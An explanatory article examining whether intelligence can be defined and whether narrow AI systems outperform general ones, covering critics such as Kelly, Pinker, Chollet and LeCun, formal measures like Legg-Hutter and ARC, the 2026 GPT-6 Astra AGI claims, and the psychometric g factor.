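# Is intelligence well defined, and do narrow AI systems beat general ones?

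## What does the objection say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Some scientists and public figures, including Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, have warned that such machines could one day cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The warnings usually concern *superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. If people built such a system and its goals conflicted with theirs, they might be unable to stop it.

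A common objection disputes the idea of a machine with superior general intelligence, rather than claims about its goals. The objectors argue that "intelligence" has no clear meaning and that a specialised machine will beat a general one at any particular job. If so, the idea of a machine that is superior across the board is confused, and fear of such a machine is too.

### Narrow and general, agent and tool

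A *narrow system* is an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess engine, for example, picks strong chess moves but can't help with a tax return. A *general system* handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The usual example is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text, which can then translate a letter, write software or explain a medical leaflet.

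Narrow and general are the ends of a scale, and many systems fall between them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single method, so it is slightly more general than a chess engine and much narrower than a language model. Breadth is also different from skill. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, whereas the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together.

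Other terms describe how a system operates, whatever its breadth. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A language model that controls a computer and has been told to book a trip is an agent. It searches, compares prices, fills in forms and tries another way when a page fails to load. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, divides this kind of ability into four parts in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: exploring the surroundings, building a model that predicts what will happen next, working out what to aim for when rewards are sparse, and planning a path while correcting course. A *tool* returns an output when a user or another program calls it, and pursues no goal beyond that call. The chess engine is a tool when someone asks it for the best move in a position. A *sub-agent* is an agent or model that another agent gives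 part of a job, as when a coding agent has a second model look for bugs.

Whether a system is narrow or general doesn't determine whether it is a tool or an agent. A driverless car is a narrow agent, and a language model that answers one question and stops is working as a general tool. So evidence that specialised systems perform better doesn't settle whether anyone will build general agents or what those agents would do.

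### The argument in four steps

Written out, the objection has two premises and two conclusions, numbered here because people who make it often run them together:

1. Intelligence has no clear definition, and there is no single scale on which to rank minds.
2. On any given task, a narrow system beats a general one.
3. So "smarter than humans at everything" is either an empty phrase or a description of something nobody can build.
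4. So arguments for catastrophic risk that rest on such a machine fail.

Premises 1 and 2 are independent. Someone who believes that IQ tests measure intelligence well can still expect a chess engine to beat a general system at chess, and someone who thinks "intelligence" is a hopeless scientific term could expect one large model to be the best at everything. Premise 2 is about performance, which researchers can measure without a theory of intelligence by counting games won or comparing a predicted protein shape with the one found by experiment.

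The objection's step to its conclusion about "smarter than humans at everything" is weaker than it looks. It relies on premise 1 to claim that the phrase is meaningless and on premise 2 to claim that nobody can build such a system. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a meaningless phrase can't describe something impossible. The phrase "better than every human at every task" also avoids the word "intelligence" and has a fairly plain meaning when applied one task at a time.

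A bigger gap is that premise 2 compares one machine with another, while the conclusion compares a machine with people. A general system could lose to the best chess engine, the best protein predictor and the best route planner, and still beat every human at all three tasks. To close the gap, the objector has to add that generality weakens a system so much that it falls below human level somewhere important. That may be true, but it is a further empirical claim that does not follow from the rest of the argument.

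### Who has argued it

Kevin Kelly's is the only well-known version that contains all four steps. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, set them out in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium. He uses animals to argue that intelligence has no single scale. Nobody has a measure that would rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks. Kelly thinks a mind is a bundle of many abilities, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

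Kelly rests premise 2 on an engineer's rule that no design can be best in every dimension at once, so a general mind would be like a Swiss-army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. Kelly also comes closer than most to filling the gap about human level, using an analogy from industry. After two hundred years, machines as a class outrun, outlift and outcut the human body, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The analogy was stronger in 2017, when a Go program could play only Go. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists evaluations of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in software engineering, cybersecurity, science, web browsing and general office work. That falls well short of beating people at everything, but it is a wider range of tasks than any industrial machine has had.

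The essay also has an argument that needs neither premise. Kelly rejects "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of brainpower holds progress back. Experiments on cells take days or years to show results, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is a reason to expect a powerful AI to move more slowly than some of the warnings assume, but only a weak reason to think that nobody can build one. Kelly's conclusion is also milder than the title. Kelly puts the chance of a runaway superhuman AI at "greater than zero", supports work on making AI friendly, and compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which warrants some precaution but should not be the basis for policy in general.

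The psychologist Steven Pinker focuses on the word "general". He finds most accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine with at least human ability in every area, circular or mystical. He argues that calling it "smarter than humans in every way" assumes we know what "smarter" means, and that the alternative is a kind of magic power to solve any problem. Pinker does accept one kind of general intelligence, the *g* of psychometrics, the science of mental testing. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and *g* is the statistical variable that captures this shared variation. He considers *g* a real quantity but not a mechanism, much as horsepower is a meaningful figure that doesn't explain how a car moves.

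Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Goals and environments vary without limit, and a basketball play that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and settings, and he expects "better and better gadgets" rather than one all-powerful mind. This argument rules out a machine that is good at every conceivable goal, but not one that is good at most of the goals people actually have. Pinker offers less support for premise 2 than Kelly does. He asks who would care whether the best driverless car was also a good babysitter, but that question is about what is worth building, not which design would perform better. Pinker was writing about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and granted that such networks had already refuted his intuitions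 about what they could do.

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argues against the scenario in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until the result leaves humanity far behind. He begins with the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He then argues that intelligence is specialized for a particular body and environment. A newborn human brain put into an octopus at the bottom of the sea, he suggests, might not last more than a few days. He concludes that intelligence is "situational" and that improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),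 a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, quotes and answers the essay passage by passage.

MIRI replied that the problem a human solves is still much broader than the problem an octopus solves, which is why people have walked on the Moon. Neither intelligence is absolutely general, but the human one is more general. That seems right, and it amounts to saying that narrow and general are ends of a scale. Chollet's essay doesn't support the whole objection, because he expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI over a long period. He denied that a single machine could then improve rapidly by redesigning itself.

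Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, has put the objection most bluntly. There is "no such thing as general intelligence", he said on a podcast in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that people feel general because they can't see what they are unable to do. For example, he says humans are poor at chess because they can't hold enough of the branching possibilities in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed. Yet LeCun thinks machines as capable as people are achievable, as he said in a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. He doesn't fear them because being intelligent does not make a thing want to dominate. That argument is about motives and doesn't depend on how well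 intelligence is defined.

LeCun also co-wrote the fullest academic case for premise 2, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their slogan is, in effect, that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. They reason that, because resources are limited, a system that devotes all its capacity to one task can usually do better at it than a system that must also cover unrelated tasks. They add that training on several tasks at once can worsen performance when the tasks require conflicting changes to the network. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

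Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception to the slogan. A combined system might match the specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Seen from outside, such a system is general, so premise 2 depends a good deal on what counts as a single system. They also propose a goal for the field, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and at useful tasks they can't. Although they hold that human intelligence isn't general and that specialists win, they still consider a machine that could overtake people at anything a sensible goal. It is therefore hard to cite them in support of the conclusion that the idea of such a machine is empty or that the machine is unattainable.

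*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from the same year, divides the objection differently. It rejects the idea of AI intelligence as a single linear quantity, which is half of premise 1. It also maintains that failures on seemingly obvious tasks do not alone show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

People who take the warnings seriously usually answer that a general agent can use narrow systems itself, as an accountant uses a calculator. They add that a system may be dangerous if it has enough of the right abilities, even if it isn't the best at everything.

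### The AGI claims of September 2026

The dispute over definitions became harder to dismiss as wordplay when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He singled out the model's skill at operating a computer, from spreadsheets to web forms. Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a financial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) puts the number of Nvidia processors behind Astra at more than 100,000, with another 400,000 to come. He had already made a similar announcement earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's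 *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

AGI Society observed a week after the release that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that Alan Turing, in the 1950 paper that proposed the Turing test, had set aside the question of what "intelligent" means because it was not well defined. He said OpenAI's founders had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He guessed that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

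OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and elsewhere the company has described it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter builds in a judgement about which work is valuable. She asked of the second, looser definition which humans it meant, smarter at what, and with which tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's very good result on its puzzles meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

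Premise 1 is strong when applied to the label "AGI". Two of the industry's most powerful executives could announce that AGI had arrived, and nobody could show whether they were right. Researchers have proposed many tests for such a claim, from Turing's imitation game to having a machine make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but none is generally accepted. However, what Astra can do with a spreadsheet is the same under every definition, and people can measure it without agreeing on what "AGI" means.

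## Can intelligence be defined precisely?

There is no agreed test for "AGI", but several researchers have given exact definitions of intelligence, two of which are equations. Some definitions measure results, one measures how efficiently a system learns, and others compare the system with an educated person. All of them require somebody to decide first which tasks matter and by how much, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

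### Results in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what existing definitions from psychologists and AI researchers had in common. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula. Pinker's definition is very similar, but he saw a separate intelligence for every goal and setting, whereas Legg and Hutter add the results together.

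An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. Chess is one environment and a maze is another. The reward takes the place of instructions, since an examiner can't count on a machine understanding what it should do, just as a psychologist can't explain a maze to a rat. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

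Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its *universal intelligence*. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided the total reward has a limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment's weight in the total is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves that weight.

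Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests already reward people for following this rule. The right answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, what comes next?" is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights.

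As a simplified example of the sum, suppose there are only two environments. In one, the agent chooses "up" or "down" at each step and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. The other is chess. Suppose the alternation game takes 2 bits to describe and chess takes 5 (real descriptions would be much longer), so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A chess engine that scores 1 at chess and 0 at alternation has a universal intelligence of 1/32, or about 0.03. A crude learning program that scores 0.9 at alternation and 0.1 at chess has a universal intelligence of 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.23, which is more than seven times the engine's.

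Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They argue that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Because their measure includes breadth, narrow systems will score very low on it even if, as the objection's second premise holds, they win every contest they enter.

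AIXI, an imaginary agent, would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. A practical test would have to sample environments and estimate the sum, which Legg and Veness acknowledged is not straightforward in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would rank. They thought humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. Many readers will conclude from this that the formula doesn't measure what they mean by intelligence.

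The worst problem is in K. A program is short or long only in a particular programming language or, in the theory, on a particular *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A well-known theorem shows that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But in the toy case three bits are enough to reverse the result, even though the engine and the crude learner stay the same. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and alternation 5. The engine then scores 0.25 and the crude learner about 0.05.

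Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved how large the effect can be. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. An agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, so the rest of an agent's behaviour barely affects its score. To give AIXI a score below 0.001, one finds out which action it takes first and makes that action lead to hell. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing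 nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these weights are contrived. The obvious fix is to allow only natural reference machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One earlier attempt favoured machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but its equations have no solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard machine.

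Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly its moves and punishes those of a given rival. Such a comparison therefore can't replace weights as a way to call one agent smarter than another. Over a limited list of tasks, though, one agent can easily beat another on every item, and then it ranks higher whatever the weights.

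### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet followed the 2017 essay against runaway AI with a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It begins by separating intelligence from skill. Developers can buy skill at a task by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. Chollet's example is a table that stores past situations and matches each new one to the nearest. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, and it would have gained nothing that it could use elsewhere. Chollet therefore counts how efficiently a system turns what it has into skills at new tasks. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes:

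value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen *scope*, or range of tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows about the task before training, measured as the share of the shortest working solution that its initial state supplies. *Experience* is the relevant and new information it receives during training. Repeating a lesson adds to a system's experience only until the system has absorbed it, so the same repetitions can add more to a slow learner's total than to a fast learner's.

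*Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a solution that worked in training falls short of one that will work in the test. A task has zero difficulty if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test. Chollet illustrates the measure with labelled points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and must then label −0.1, which is also "true". The shortest rule that fits the training points, "true if above zero", gets this wrong, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

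Suppose two systems each start with priors of 0.2 and reach full skill, 1, at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needs 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), which is 1. The second needs 0.8 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), which is 0.5, so on this measure the first is twice as intelligent even though they are equally good at the task.

This definition explains why we can infer so little about a chess engine's intelligence from its victories. It also differs from Legg and Hutter's, which would count an agent as intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, even if it only looked up ready-made answers in a gigantic table. Chollet's formula would give that agent a low score because it had the answers from the start. The two formulas are closer on other kinds of efficiency. An agent that learns faster also scores higher under Legg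 and Hutter's, because it collects more reward, and neither formula counts computing power, although Chollet allows that a variant could. Legg and Hutter argued against counting it because if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

The sharper disagreement is about scope. Chollet denies that there is an absolute scale for all possible minds and compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb Everest, but would die on Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest computer algorithms. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence must name its scope, and that human tasks are the only scope anyone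 can currently assess.

Chollet acknowledges that this leaves the scope and the value of each task as choices. The formula also uses shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. This wouldn't trouble Chollet much, because he offered the definition as useful for research rather than as the only true one.

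### What the ARC puzzles measure

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after", and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new case. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles in the final test are secret, so developers can't train on them.

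People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the first version's private test scored 97% and 98%. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. When it launched, every leading model tested scored below 1% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026).

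GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 depended heavily on its *harness*, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize ran the same model in two of them. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. An adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

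| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting makes almost no difference with the adapter, but without the adapter, scores range over 45 percentage points, and the model does better with no extra reasoning than with a little. This suggests that the standard score depends a good deal on how well Astra writes notes to itself, as well as on how well it works out the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the 99.9% figure and called the benchmark saturated. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states the objection in its title.

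Chollet's formula applies to "a system" but has no rule for where the system ends. A fair argument for the adapter is that human players keep their train of thought between moves, and taking that away from a model is like making a person with amnesia play from a notebook. The standard harness, however, lets researchers compare companies' models on equal terms. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and now reports both scores. Such a score measures a model together with its harness, so it means little unless both are named.

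The games also come close to measuring learning efficiency directly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them and recorded how many actions they took. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. But these figures cover only what Astra did inside each game. Chollet's formula also divides by what the system knew beforehand, and Astra's training had given it an enormous amount of knowledge. ARC's designers try to make that knowledge irrelevant by using unfamiliar games, but they don't measure how much of it helps. Astra's scores are therefore strong evidence that it can learn new games quickly, but they don't measure its intelligence as Chollet's formula defines it.

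### Matching an educated adult

Other researchers use people as the yardstick from the start. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose range of mental abilities, and skill in each, are at least those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. Ten broad abilities are worth ten points each, and only a system with all 100 counts as AGI. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

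| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The list is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and retain new information, such as a user's preferences between conversations. A system with that gap and perfect marks everywhere else would score 90, though a person with the same profile would be severely disabled. The list also leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict which jobs a system could do.

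Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but somebody else could weight them differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the theory fixes the broad list of abilities but leaves the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the rule for combining the results to the researchers' discretion. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 52%, but no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. The arbitrariness that Leike and Hutter exposed can reverse a ranking only when each system is better at something, as with the chess engine and the crude learner in the toy case.

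*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids a single total. It rates performance and generality separately, on a plan modelled on the levels of driving automation, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of 2024 were only "emerging AGI", the level below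 competent, and the paper's 2025 update kept that rating, according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

Skilled adults are a demanding but sensible comparison, since employers hire people trained for the job. The scheme also distinguishes systems that are superhuman but narrow from those that are broad but mediocre, which a single ranking would not. It is weakest on breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead. "Most tasks" is also vague without a list of tasks. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a new list of cognitive abilities to test.

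### The case against "general"

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues reject nearly all of these definitions in their paper arguing for specialised AI. They say a useful definition of the field's goal must be feasible, so that someone could in principle reach the goal; consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that every definition they examine fails at least one of these tests.

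They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources can do well in all computable environments, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support. Infeasibility may rule out the definition as an engineering target, but a measure can be useful even if nothing can reach its limit. The Kelvin scale is useful even though nothing can be cooled to absolute zero. The reference machine is a more serious problem for the definition than feasibility is.

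The charge of inconsistency is against Hendrycks and colleagues, Chollet, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all tie generality to what humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans aren't general. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who has no hope of beating a good chess program. They say people call him brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. They expect the objection that this is a quarrel about a word, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a field, because a mistaken idea of generality can lead researchers to aim only at imitating humans. That is a reason to choose a better name. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human-breadth AI", the charge of inconsistency would no longer apply, and the numbers in their table would be the same.

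The strongest of the three complaints is that a definition can't be assessed, and they direct it at OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing that would take an ever-growing set of tasks. Oddly, this wording appears twice in their table of failed definitions. They label it inconsistent where they credit it to Morris and colleagues, and impossible to assess where they credit it to OpenAI. They do say some definitions fail in more than one way.

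Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress toward their own goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, by how fast a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's idea, as they acknowledge, but doesn't use humans as the benchmark. It is also easier to test than a list of everything a system can do. But a tester still has to pick the tasks, and they limit these to tasks with "utility", a term they deliberately leave undefined. If two systems learn different things quickly, which one ranks higher could depend on who decides what is useful. This leaves open the same choice that Legg and Hutter left in the reference machine and Chollet left in the scope.

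Their paper also continues an argument from December 2025. After LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every computable environment. Hassabis called the brain general because, like an idealised computer, it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain resembles an idealised computer, they say, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

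Each side has a point, but neither has found a good way to measure generality. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. Even a cheap programmable chip could compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, so meeting the standard doesn't distinguish a person from a chip. LeCun's standard is too hard, because most possible problems have no pattern to find and nobody is worse off for being unable to solve them. The practical test is how well a system performs, with realistic resources, on problems that somebody has a reason to care about. By that standard, people are much more general than a chess engine, and a machine could be more general than people.

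### Vague or incoherent?

The objection to warnings about AI depends on the claim that the idea of a machine smarter than humans is confused, and the faults in definitions of intelligence don't establish that. A vague term such as "tall" has borderline cases, but some people are certainly tall. An incoherent term, such as "round square", sets conditions that nothing could meet. The objector has to find a similar contradiction in the idea of a machine smarter than humans.

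Leike and Hutter's theorem means that no machine could do at least as well as every rival in every computable environment and better in some, because for each rival there is an environment made to suit it. But warnings about superintelligence don't depend on such a machine. Bostrom's term covers "virtually all domains of interest", which is vague in borderline cases but not contradictory. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that whatever philosophers decide about the word, some difference between human and chimpanzee brains has given humans control over the planet's fate. This shows that there is something real to define, but not how to rank two machines with different strengths.

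Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared defining AGI to a long drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. At the start, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination because the route is the same whichever town the driver wants, and the driver needs an address only near the end. On this view, arguments about the exact meaning of AGI should grow as AI improves, and they are a sign that AGI is getting close rather than evidence that there is no such destination.

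Arguments over what counts as AGI have grown. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI*, which does give a specific definition. Forrester complains that he then argued from a different list, ten requirements he had named in a bet, and that several of these look more like superintelligence. Forrester and Marcus both treated AGI as a coherent concept but disagreed about what a machine has to do to qualify.

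Irving's comparison works only if the possible destinations are close together compared with the length of the drive, and they may not be. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose on seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list but didn't change on the other three, including memory storage, which stayed at zero. If a few abilities lag for decades while machines far exceed people at the rest, different definitions will put the arrival of AGI decades apart, and "AGI" will be a poor name for any single event. If the lagging abilities catch up within a few years, the choice of definition will make little difference to the date.

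## Do AI systems have one general ability that can be measured?

Intelligence might be measurable without an agreed definition, just as thermometers gave useful readings for more than a century before physicists could explain what temperature is. Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, but they have measured differences in mental ability since the early 1900s by relying on a pattern in people's test scores. If the scores of AI systems follow the same pattern, a single scale of ability could be useful for them too.

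### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. Researchers have since found positive correlations in almost every set of mental tests they have given to large groups of people. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means there is no such tendency. An invented but realistic set of four tests might give these correlations:

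| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Pinker's *g* is an example of a *general factor*, a single variable that accounts for much of the correlation between tests. The simplest model treats a person's score on a test as the factor multiplied by a number called the test's *loading*, plus a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two tests, gives the square of vocabulary's loading. The result is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern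 puzzles and 0.5 for mental rotation.

If one factor is enough to explain the correlations between the tests, a test's loading shouldn't depend on which other tests we use to calculate it. In this example, vocabulary's loading is still 0.8 when we replace pattern puzzles with mental rotation. Real scores never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that fit best.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with the factor. For these four tests the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average about 44%. When people take real sets of tests, the general factor usually accounts for between 40% and 50% of the variation. More than half of the variation has other sources, so two people with the same *g* can have quite different strengths.

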